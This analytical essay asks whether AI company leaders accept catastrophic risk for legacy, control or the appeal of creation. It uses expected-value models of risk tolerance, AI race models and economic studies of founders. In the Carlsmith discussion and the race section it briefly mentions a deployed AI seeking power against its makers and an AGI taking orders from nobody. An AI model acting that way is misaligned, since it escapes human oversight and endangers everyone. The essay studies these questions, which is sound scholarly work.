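# Legacy, control over the future and the appeal of creation as motives of AI builders

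## The claim that builders accept danger for non-monetary rewards

A handful of companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or exceed people across almost all intellectual work. Several of the people who run those companies or lead their research say publicly that the technology could kill everyone, yet they keep building it. The obvious explanation is money. Another possible explanation is that they want a place in history, a say in which values shape the future, or the experience of making a new kind of mind.

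The three companies that matter most are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who previously worked at OpenAI, is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others and later started his own AI company. Here, "AI builder" means a founder, chief executive or leading researcher with real influence over whether and how companies make the most advanced AI. "Catastrophe" means human extinction or a disaster of similar scale.

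The dangers these people describe are large. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Amodei has given odds of 10 to 25 percent that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a wider category than extinction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are fierce critics of the industry, collect Amodei's and Legg's statements in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement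 to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In July 2026 more than a thousand people in the industry, including Amodei, signed an open letter warning that AI development could outpace anyone's ability to control it. Most signatories then went back to work on more powerful AI. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) complained that they were begging the world to make them brake while pressing the accelerator. He slightly overstates the contrast in Amodei's case. Thompson says Amodei urged a "global pause", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and asks for a slower pace. Still, Amodei has put the odds of catastrophe in double digits and is building the technology that might cause it.

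### Two claims in one

The explanation from non-monetary rewards assumes both that AI builders have such motives and that these motives raise their risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. A surgeon who loves fame may refuse a reckless operation because a patient's death would ruin their reputation. A builder who wants a place in history has a similar reason for care, since human extinction would leave nobody to remember them.

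A diary in which a founder dreams of immortality would support the claim that builders want non-monetary rewards, but not the claim that they accept danger to get them. Evidence for the second claim has to tie the reward to a dangerous decision. For example, a builder might say that the glory is worth the danger, or turn down a safer course whose only drawback was that somebody else would get the credit.

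### Three motives

A legacy motive is the wish to be remembered, especially after death, as someone who made transformative AI. A control motive is the wish to decide, or have a large say in, the values and institutions of the future. A creation motive is the appeal of discovering how to make a new kind of mind and of making it, apart from any fame or power that follows. All three differ from the wish for money, the enjoyment of present status and the wish to do good, though one person may have all of these motives.

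A hypothetical case separates these motives. Mara, an engineer, has nearly worked out how to build AGI, and everyone wants her notes. She can accept only one offer for them.

- If she wants above all for posterity to remember her, she goes to the laboratory that will name the system after her, even though she must leave the project at once and will have no say in its use.
- If she wants control, she prefers a permanent vote on the system's values, under a contract that hides her part in it for ever.
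- If making the thing is what draws her, she takes an unnamed job at the bench, with no vote, where she can finish the design herself.
- If she wants money, she sells to the highest bidder.
- If she enjoys status now, she accepts a year of prizes and magazine covers for a lesser product that everyone will have forgotten in ten years.
- If she wants to do the most good, and thinks the design dangerous, she gives the notes to the most careful team she can find, for nothing, and lets them spend twenty years checking it.

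In practice, the head of an AI company cannot choose these rewards separately. The job brings wealth, fame, influence over the system and a close view of the discovery, and whoever holds it can also sincerely believe that it does good. A builder's decision to stay is therefore very weak evidence of which reward keeps them there. Better evidence comes from the rare occasions when a builder has to choose between some of these rewards and others.

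### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives one of the more careful lists of reasons why decision-makers might deploy a highly capable AI system that will in fact seek power against their wishes, though they may not know it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, wrote it while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He names profit, power, the chance to solve social problems such as disease, prestige or "credit", the thrill and momentum of scientific progress, the need to keep up with a competitor, and the wish to stop someone else from deploying first. He also lists reasons not to deploy, which are legal and reputational consequences, fear for oneself and one's family, and concern for everyone else. Most of the reasons to deploy assume that the system will behave as intended, but he notes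 that decision-makers may expect some of the benefits, at least for a while, even from a system that later turns on them.

Power and prestige, two items on the list, resemble the control and legacy motives, and the thrill of science resembles the creation motive. Carlsmith doesn't weight the items, and he calls the cost-benefit scheme behind them a toy model. He also gives little evidence for them. He cites nothing for prestige, and for the thrill of science he points to a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the prospect of discovery being "too sweet".

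Carlsmith thinks some actors may knowingly accept a real chance of their own death or permanent loss of power. He observes in a footnote that many people have risked their lives for power, for glory, "even scientific discovery". He gives no examples, though few readers would demand any. The observation is weaker evidence about AI builders than it might seem, because a test pilot or a polar explorer risks mainly their own life, while an AI builder risks everybody's. Carlsmith needs it only to rebut the idea that no one would knowingly risk death. Elsewhere in the report, he himself distinguishes the danger that a less than fully altruistic actor will accept from the danger that society and all later generations would accept.

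Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone. They describe the choice facing an OpenAI researcher who sees the risk. If the researcher stays away, OpenAI or Google probably destroys the world anyway. If the researcher joins, they earn a six- or seven-figure salary and, if everyone survives, perhaps gain extra power and fame from having been on the winning team. Each person therefore has an incentive to contribute to a result that kills them all.

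Yudkowsky and Soares say that this passage is exaggerated and that they include it partly because a certain kind of cynic expects it, so quoting it as their own explanation misrepresents them. They think it contains a little truth, mainly because of remarks Musk made in June 2025. Musk said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, that he would rather be a participant than a spectator, and that even if it turned out badly he would at least like to be alive to see it. He was describing a motive other than money in his own words, but he didn't mention fame or power, and wanting to watch something happen is not quite the same as wanting to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no evidence that builders are motivated by the fame and power of being on the winning team. The technology critic Tristan Harris has relayed a related account of what insiders say in private.

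In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk are motivated by something close to control. He thinks it is too cynical to attribute their rivalry to money alone, since each has plenty. In his account, each believes that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would do best if his own company won. Cowen describes them as selfish "along the metric of power" and says they see selfishness and altruism as pointing the same way. By power he means a general ability to get things done ahead of others, without implying coercion. His evidence is the reporter Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* and the continued rise in spending on computing despite talk of a pause, though the pursuit of profit would explain that spending equally well.

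### Rival explanations

The claim must first rule out money as the explanation. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) objects that talk of AI apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and weapons while tech executives "get incredibly rich", in the words that introduce the piece. Cowen's answer to the money explanation, that these men already have plenty, is not strong. People with plenty often want more, and the answer doesn't apply to researchers whose lives are transformed by an AI salary. A better test is whether builders choose more money or more control when they can't have both.

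The "someone else will build it" argument holds that refusing to build would not prevent the technology and might leave it to worse people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and his November essay adds that authoritarian states must not get there first. If the argument is sound, even a builder with little tolerance for risk could go ahead when the total risk is high, because staying out would hardly lower it. But the argument does not explain why anyone would want to take part. A person convinced that AGI was coming regardless could campaign for a treaty or work on something unrelated. The wish to take part has to come from something else, and Musk's preference for participating over watching shows how easily that wish and the argument are confused.

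Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the sincerity of the version about China. They say that nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began, and that people who truly dreaded both outcomes would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. The complaint about treaties was made in 2025 and is now dated, because Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

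Amodei describes his motive as duty. He began as a biologist. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. Amodei writes that he entered AI to speed up medicine, and that he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the whole industry safer by attracting talent and customers, which would press rivals to copy good practice. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A builder moved by duty alone would also step aside for someone more careful. Outsiders can hardly check whether a builder would do so, because if Cowen's reading of Roose is right, each of the leading men thinks he is the careful one.

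A sense of duty can also lead builders to accept danger. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The related successor view holds that AI replacing humanity could be acceptable or even good, with machines as our heirs. People who hold this view may accept risks that horrify most others, even if they do not want fame, power or the pleasure of invention, because they do not count humanity's replacement as a loss.

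Builders may, however, privately think the danger is small. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. A builder who believes this needs no special reward to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many executives accept the arguments in the abstract without feeling them, which would explain why they talk about extinction with so little grief or horror. They add that the field has grown used to frightening numbers. By their account, structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure in a bridge over fifty years, while AI researchers casually swap double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of doom. They label much of this psychological explanation as guesswork.

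Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which wanting a project to go ahead leads a person to judge it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they spoke to many of the future heads of AI laboratories before the companies existed, argue that people who took the danger fully to heart in 2015 did not found AI companies, so the founders are those who had persuaded themselves to worry less. This explanation only partly competes with the claim that builders accept danger for non-monetary rewards, because any of those rewards could motivate the reasoning. For example, a builder who longs to make the discovery might therefore put the risk at 2 percent when a disinterested judge would put it at 20 percent. That builder may have no more tolerance for catastrophe than the judge has, but the longing has still made the world more dangerous by lowering the builder's estimate of the risk.

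Some critics see talk of extinction as marketing. If they are right, builders are not accepting a danger they believe in, and there is no such choice to explain. The blogger Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, mocks "existential risk" as Anthropic's marketing department and notes how neatly a resignation, a threat report and Amodei's September essay followed one another within days. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. The pseudonymous LessWrong contributor rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, writes that the chief executives signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up, so the sensible course is to ignore whatever the laboratories say about risk.

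Yudkowsky and Soares reply in a second supplement, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, that whether a warning is profitable has no bearing on whether it is true. They also say that they and others, who had no company to promote, gave the warning years before these companies existed, and that they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They add that executives often play down the danger when mentioning it would be awkward. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but before Congress in 2023 he spoke of privacy, disinformation and jobs and did not mention that threat.

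The reply refutes the idea that the industry invented the fear, but it does not show that any particular executive is sincere. In their other supplement, the same two men suspect that talk of world-ending AI brought founders attention and tens of millions of dollars around 2015. Acts that involve personal sacrifice or risk are better evidence of sincerity. Thompson recounts that Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, still an Anthropic employee, publicly agreed with him that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. Neither man is a chief executive, but some of the people doing the work clearly hold this belief, and for them at least the puzzle remains.

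### Four grades of evidence

Claims about a person's motives can be sorted into four grades by the evidence for them. A motive is documented when the evidence is the person's own words or records, as when Amodei writes that he came to AI for the sake of medicine. It is reported when the evidence is another person's account, as when *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Amodei as a man who thinks he is building the bomb and must get there before the reckless do. VandeHei, a journalist, drew this description from Roose's book and interviews, so it is third-hand.

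An inferred motive is one that someone reads from conduct. In a passing remark in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) infers from Musk's path from alarm in 2014 to building AI himself that he wanted to control as much of it as he could. Musk's conduct is public, but it also fits his own explanation, that AI was coming anyway. An assumed motive has no specific evidence behind it. Examples are the fame and power that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine for the winning team, and the prestige on Carlsmith's list.

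The grades describe where a claim comes from and are only a rough guide to how far to believe it. A chief executive's essay and a private note both count as documented, but the essay was written to persuade readers. An inference from a choice that cost someone a fortune can be stronger evidence than either. The two halves of the claim also need separate grades, because a founder's wish for a place in history may be documented beyond dispute while its effect on the danger that founder will accept is still assumed.

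## How each reward would change the risk a builder accepts

Suppose that Mara, the engineer who has nearly worked out how to build AGI, keeps her notes and must decide whether to finish the system herself. She thinks it might kill everyone, including her. Once she has said what she wants and how much she wants it, we can calculate how high that probability would have to be before she stopped. The calculation uses expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

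Let S be the value the builder places on surviving, including the value she places on other people's survival. Set S at 100 and extinction at 0. If building brings her nothing extra, and the world is safe as long as she stays out, she is sure of 100 by staying out and gets less on average by building if it carries any risk of extinction. She therefore accepts no risk.

If she also receives a reward R for building a system that people survive, and p is the probability that it causes extinction, building is worth (1 − p)(S + R) on average, where S is the value she places on survival. With S at 100 and R at 10, building is worth 110(1 − p), compared with a certain 100 if she doesn't build, so she goes ahead as long as p is no more than 9.1 percent. With R at 50, half the value she places on survival, the limit rises to 33.3 percent, or one chance in three of killing everybody.

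The last piece is the "someone else will build it" argument. Let q be the probability of extinction if she stays out and others build instead. Staying out is then worth only (1 − q)S, and she proceeds while

p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)S/(S + R)

If q is 20 percent, her limit is 20 percent with no reward, 27.3 percent with R at 10, and 46.7 percent with R at 50. The reward therefore explains only the risk she accepts above 20 percent.

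The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is one of the few people who have published a limit of their own, which *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses. His "Faust parameter" is 2 percent. He would not consider an extinction risk below that a good enough reason to halt AI development, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them. In Mara's terms, his q is above zero even if nobody builds AI, and his 2 percent need not reflect any personal reward.

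Häggström, a mathematician, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. At Mara's limit of 9.1 percent, it would take only eight releases to reach that point.

### Making the system and watching it arrive

Mara can enjoy fame or power only if people survive. The satisfaction of having made the thing is different, because she may have it from the moment the system first works, and a catastrophe a month later cannot take that month away. Call this reward C. She collects it whether or not disaster follows, so building is worth (1 − p)S + C and the limit becomes

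p ≤ q + C/S

| Reward for building | Limit if q = 0 | Limit if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| 10, only if people survive | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| 10, even in catastrophe | 10% | 30% |
| 50, only if people survive | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| 50, even in catastrophe | 50% | 70% |

The difference hardly matters for a small reward, but it widens as the reward grows. However much Mara wants fame, she would never build a system that was certain to kill everyone to get it, because then she would get none. The creation motive has no such limit, and if C were as large as S, she would build even with extinction certain. Hardly anyone values an experience as highly as the rest of their own life and everybody else's, but at equal strength the creation motive raises the risk a builder accepts more than the other two do. This holds only if the satisfaction comes before the disaster. Mara would get very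 little satisfaction if the system killed people within an hour of first working.

Wanting to see AGI arrive differs from wanting to create it, and Musk's remark about being alive to see it is closer to the first. If AGI is coming whatever Mara does, she will see it whether or not she helps build it, so this wish doesn't change the risk she accepts. It matters only to the extent that her refusal might prevent AGI. Suppose that seeing AGI is worth 50 to her and that, if she refuses, others will still build it with a probability of 90 percent. Refusing then lowers the expected value of seeing it by only 5, and the wish raises her limit by five percentage points. Insiders also get a better view, which adds a little more.

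### Who has to survive for a legacy to last

Fame depends on other people living after us, and Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that a great deal else does too. Scheffler, a philosopher who does not believe in personal survival after death, uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of others. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live out a normal span but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most of them would feel profound dismay and that many would no longer see the point of their work. A cancer researcher might lose heart because the cure may be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help patients only for a short time. Artists and scholars who work for an imagined audience might lose heart too.

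Part of the dismay would be grief for loved ones whom the asteroid kills. To exclude that grief, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody dies early, but he still finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people would lose confidence in many of their activities. If it is right, then in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, since we already know that everyone now alive will die and we carry on cheerfully.

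The argument implies that Mara would lose more than her fame if humanity went extinct, because much of what makes her present life worth living also depends on later generations. Scheffler also observes that many people feel that being "gone" really consists in being forgotten. A builder who feels this way has a strong reason to keep humanity alive, but she also has a reason to build, because if she stays out and the world is safe, posterity will survive without having heard of her. A reward that depends entirely on survivors can therefore still raise her risk limit from zero to 33.3 percent.

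There are other reasons to doubt that the afterlife conjecture would restrain a builder. Scheffler's imagined people know that the end is coming, while a builder faces only a probability of it, and if a system killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to lose heart. Scheffler is also conjecturing about how people would react, and he does not claim that everyone would react the same way. The narrator of James's novel exempts people with an "egotism so powerful that no external catastrophe can prevail against it". It would take evidence to show whether founders are more like those people or more like the cancer researcher.

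Scheffler is less sure about intellectual work. He sees some appeal both in the idea that it would keep its value if humanity were about to disappear and in the idea that it would not. Games are a clearer exception. A hotel on a Monopoly board matters only within the game, so news of human extinction does not make it any more pointless than it was. The creation motive could fit either pattern. If building a mind is to its maker what cancer research is to the researcher, catastrophe would spoil the achievement and C would shrink. If it is more like solving a puzzle for its own sake, C would keep its full value. If half of a reward of 50 would outlast the catastrophe, the limit is 40 percent.

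On the successor view, machines might remember the builder even after human extinction. If Mara is certain that they would survive and honour her, she gets her legacy whether or not humans survive. The legacy then works like C, and a legacy worth 50 raises her limit to 50 percent instead of 33.3. If she also values a world of machine heirs half as much as human survival, she loses 50 instead of 100 if humans go extinct, and her limit reaches 100 percent.

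Scheffler considers a similar possibility in a footnote, in which a new species of nonhuman persons appears as humans die out. He thinks this might provide some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival or that we would feel personally connected to such a future. A believer in machine heirs could answer that systems trained on human writing are related to us closely enough. This disagreement greatly affects how much risk a builder would accept.

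### When the wish to be remembered makes a builder careful

A builder who wants a good name also has reason to fear failure. Suppose that living through a disaster that people survive, such as a long collapse of the power grid and the economy, is worth 40 to Mara. With q at 0 and R at 50, building is worth 150 if all goes well and 40 if it does not, so her limit is 45.5 percent. If the survivors would blame her, and the disgrace would lower the value of the bad outcome by 60, to −20, her limit falls to 29.4 percent. A stronger wish to be well remembered increases both the prize and the penalty, so whether it makes her bolder or more cautious depends on which increases more.

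With the same reward, she would accept up to a 33.3 percent chance of extinction. That is higher than her limit for a disaster that people survive and blame her for, because extinction would leave nobody to blame her. On these numbers, her limit for extinction is the higher of the two whenever she counts disgrace as a loss of more than 40.

Tan (2025) similarly argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a financial liability due only after an existential disaster is useless, since no one would be alive to pay it. Tan, who works in finance, proposes that developers hand over capital in advance and forfeit it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm follows. Disgrace could work in much the same way if colleagues and the public condemned a reckless decision when a builder made it. A builder who cares about reputation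 would then be punished for recklessness even where the feared disaster would leave no one to judge it.

A builder who is already famous would also accept less risk. If Mara's earlier work has already earned her a place in the history books worth 50 to her, extinction would erase that too. Staying out is now worth 150, so for a further reward of 50 she would accept at most a 25 percent risk of extinction, down from 33.3 percent.

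A legacy-seeker loses little from delay alone. Future generations will hardly care whether AGI came in 2030 or 2040, so a builder who is sure of being first can spend ten years on safety and be just as famous. Suppose R is 50 and the risk is 20 percent today but would be 5 percent after ten more years of work. Building now is then worth 120, and waiting is worth 142.5.

A rival might finish first during those years. If the rival runs the same 20 percent risk that Mara would run today, she gets only the chance of survival without fame, worth 80 on average. She should then hurry if she thinks the probability of being beaten is above 36 percent. With R at 10, that threshold rises to 67 percent. With no reward she would never hurry, because the rival's system would be no more dangerous than her own rushed one.

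A builder may also die while waiting, and a ten-year wait is riskier at seventy than at thirty. But mortality also gives people a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with fame. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He finds that, for people who already exist, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Mara's formula shows how this can happen. If she expects forty more years of life without AGI and four hundred with it, and counts only years of life, her limit is 90 percent.

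A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks. An ageing founder who is in a hurry may therefore be seeking glory or trying to live longer.

### Control and the race against rivals

So far q has been fixed, but in a race it depends on how careful the other builders are, which depends on how much they want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works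 as intended rather than causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Each team can trim its precautions slightly to improve its chance of winning, at the cost of a slightly higher chance of disaster if it does win. The higher its enmity, the more it gains by trimming. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is

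1 − μ/(en)

where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability counts compared with skimping on safety. Once μ is as large as en, the risk is zero.

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60 percent with five. If two teams at full enmity can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close challenger takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

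The control motive produces enmity in this sense even if the builders don't hate each other. Mara's own success is worth S + R to her and a rival's is worth only S, so her e, the share of value she loses when a rival wins, is R/(S + R). This is 0.09 when R is 10 and 0.33 when R is 50. With five builders, μ at 1 and no information, the race would be safe if they all valued control at 10, but would carry a 40 percent risk if they all valued it at 50. The AI chiefs Cowen describes, who each think the others unfit to hold such power, would have a high e.

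A wish for fame can have a similar effect, since coming second may mean obscurity. But historians can credit two inventors with the same discovery, while two people who want opposite things cannot both have the final say over a system. If AGI left humanity alive but took orders from nobody, its maker might be famous but would have no power over it, so someone who wants control has an extra reason to make sure the system obeys.

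Finishing first also doesn't guarantee control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first state to develop AGI may be less likely than it seems to gain a decisive advantage. The same doubt applies to a company's founder. If Mara has only an even chance of getting control worth 50, its expected value is 25, and the highest risk she would accept drops from 33.3 to 20 percent.

Two newer models, both mainly about rivalry between states, differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. In Tan's, whoever deploys first takes nearly the whole prize, but both sides suffer equally if the system goes wrong, so that harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Tan calls the range in which players deploy even though they expect to lose on average the "suicide region". Mara's formula works the same way if q always equals p, meaning that a rival would build an equally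 dangerous system if she didn't. She would then proceed for any reward, however small, at any risk short of certain extinction.

A player who believes its own system is safer has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the harm ruin would do multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success. If Mara gives herself a 90 percent chance of success and her rival 80 percent, the premium is a tenth of that harm. People who most dread catastrophe may therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan finds this reasoning in the public justifications of Amodei, Altman and Musk. A builder can reason this way without wanting fame or power, although someone who wants power may find the argument easy to believe.

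Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, each of two states can either pause or accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe by racing. They replace enmity with a "winner's advantage" and allow catastrophe to be far worse than losing. If catastrophe is bad enough, both states do better to pause, even if each cares only for itself. If it is less severe, or the two states are nearly level, both may race. Under some conditions each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard races.

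The two models differ mainly over what restraint achieves. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival's system would be just as likely to go wrong. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause makes an unsafe system less likely to come first. Tan's assumption looks too strong for a builder who can influence others. If Mara's refusal gained even a year for safety work, or led one competitor to slow down, the loss from ruin would no longer cancel out. Caring more about other people would also lower the highest risk she would accept. If it raised S from 100 to 300, and q were back at 0, she would accept a risk of at most 14.3 percent for a reward of 50.

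### Limits of the model

The numbers are illustrations, because nobody has measured how much any AI builder values survival, fame or control, and the limits depend entirely on the ratios between those values. The formula also assumes that a builder would trade all these things at a fixed rate. It cannot represent the many people who would refuse to gamble with everyone's life at any odds.

Even people who accept expected value as a guide disagree about extreme cases. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which seems like a lot for one product. But he does not condemn the gamble on that calculation alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

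Mara's limit also applies only to her. A bystander who shares none of her reward, and who would be safe if she stayed out, has a limit of zero. Häggström compares Altman to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver, unlike Altman, asks the passengers first.

The calculation takes p as given, so it leaves out motivated reasoning, which could matter more than any of the differences between rewards. Real builders also have options that Mara lacks, such as slowing down, sharing safety research or pressing for regulation.

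Nobody can infer a builder's motive from the highest risk she would accept, because different motives can lead to the same limit. A builder might accept a risk of up to 33.3 percent because she wants a legacy worth 50 and thinks the world is safe without her. She might also have that limit because she wants a legacy worth 20 and thinks others would run a 20 percent risk, or because she wants nothing for herself and thinks others would run a 33.3 percent risk. Häggström warns that speculating about other people's psychology is fraught and may be uncharitable. His own suggestions for why AI leaders press on include competition and overconfidence, but not fame or love of discovery.

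## Studies of founders, executives, scientists and the wish to be remembered

Economists estimate how much people value the non-monetary rewards of work by looking at the pay they give up for them. Suppose somebody turns down a salary of $100,000 for a job that pays $80,000 and allows more freedom. If the two jobs are otherwise alike, the freedom is worth at least $20,000 a year to that person. Economists call this gap in pay a compensating differential, and they have looked for it among business owners and scientists, who resemble AI builders in some ways. A differential is evidence that people want a non-monetary reward, but not that they would endanger anyone to get it.

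### Lower earnings for the self-employed

Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, compared what people earn in their own businesses with what they could earn as employees. People who had been in business for ten years earned a median of 35 percent less than they could have in paid employment. The gap was similar across industries and on three measures of self-employment income. Hamilton also ruled out the simplest explanation, that less able employees are the ones who leave to work for themselves. The true gap may be larger, because the figures for employees leave out fringe benefits.

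Hamilton suggested that owners accept less money for the pleasure of "being their own boss". Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, points out that Hamilton could not test this. He adds that Hamilton's data probably understate what the self-employed earn, and that correcting for this narrows the earnings gap but doesn't close it.

A bigger difficulty is that most self-employed people differ greatly from the founder of an AI company. 80,000 Hours' *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs*, a review by a careers charity, separates owners of incorporated businesses from the rest. On average, the incorporated owners did well on aptitude tests and had earned more than similar workers when they were employees. The unincorporated owners had lower test scores and had earned little as employees. The people who gain most from switching to self-employment tend to combine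 high ability with minor rule-breaking as teenagers. A median taken over both groups may therefore hide the fact that the people most like technology founders earn more by going into business.

Earnings can also be low because people are trying out self-employment to see how much they can make. Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, observe that people often move between paid work and self-employment, as they would if they were experimenting in this way. Suppose an engineer on $100,000 a year starts a business that brings in $60,000 in its first year. It has a one-in-five chance of earning $200,000 a year after that, and if it won't, she goes back to her old salary. Over ten years she can expect $1.14 million, compared with $1 million if she had never tried. In a survey of first-year owners she would seem to be giving up $40,000 for independence,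 though she cares only about money. Experimentation explains low earnings in the early years better than it explains a gap after ten years, because people who were only experimenting should have gone back to paid work by then.

Owners risk their savings as well as their salaries. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, studied American investment in companies whose shares do not trade publicly. Households often put a large sum into a single such company, so one failure can cost them much of what they own. Investors normally want a higher return for bearing more risk, but these companies returned no more than publicly traded ones. One possible explanation is that owners get large non-monetary benefits from having a business. If so, they resemble the AI builder in the theory more closely than Hamilton's self-employed do, because they accept risk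 as well as lower pay for a reward other than money. However, the risk is mostly to their own households.

Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen mention two other explanations. Owners may like long shots, as buyers of lottery tickets do, or they may overestimate the chance that their company will survive. An owner who overestimates that chance takes a bad gamble without knowing it. An AI builder who goes ahead may likewise have misjudged the danger.

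Owners of private companies may in fact earn extra for the risk they bear. Kartashova (2014), in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, applied the same method to newer data from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which covers American households. Private companies returned far more than public ones between 1999 and 2007, but their returns were much closer from 2008 to 2010. If owners are usually compensated for their risk, their willingness to bear it is poor evidence of a love of independence.

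### Founders who keep control

Wasserman tests the control motive more directly by asking what happens to a company when its founder holds on to power. In one case, Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of its five board seats. The board then replaced him as chief executive, and his successor led the company to a sale for $375 million in 2006. Cirne conceded that he could never have created so much value, but he painfully regretted the early decisions that had led to his replacement. At his next company, New Relic, he kept both the top job and control of the board, even though he expected this to limit the company's value. Another founder, at the computer-services company Steria, turned away co-founders and outside investors because he wanted to stay "master of his own destiny". He remained chief executive, and the company's growth slowed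 markedly.

To see whether such cases are typical, Wasserman used annual surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-sciences startups from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. About half the companies answered more than once, so he could follow them as their founders gained or lost control. He also adjusted for each company's age, funding and staff experience.

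Each point of founder control went with a valuation about 15 percent lower when Wasserman followed the same companies over time, and about 18 percent lower when he compared all of them. He reports falls of 17.1 and 22.0 percent, but he misconverts his coefficients, and those figures are how much more a company is worth with one point less of control. Companies under tighter founder control had also raised roughly a quarter to a third less money for each point. Valuations did not differ in companies up to two years old, but they did from the third year. Wasserman had expected a larger difference in industries that need a lot of capital, such as semiconductors, but found no significant difference between those industries and others.

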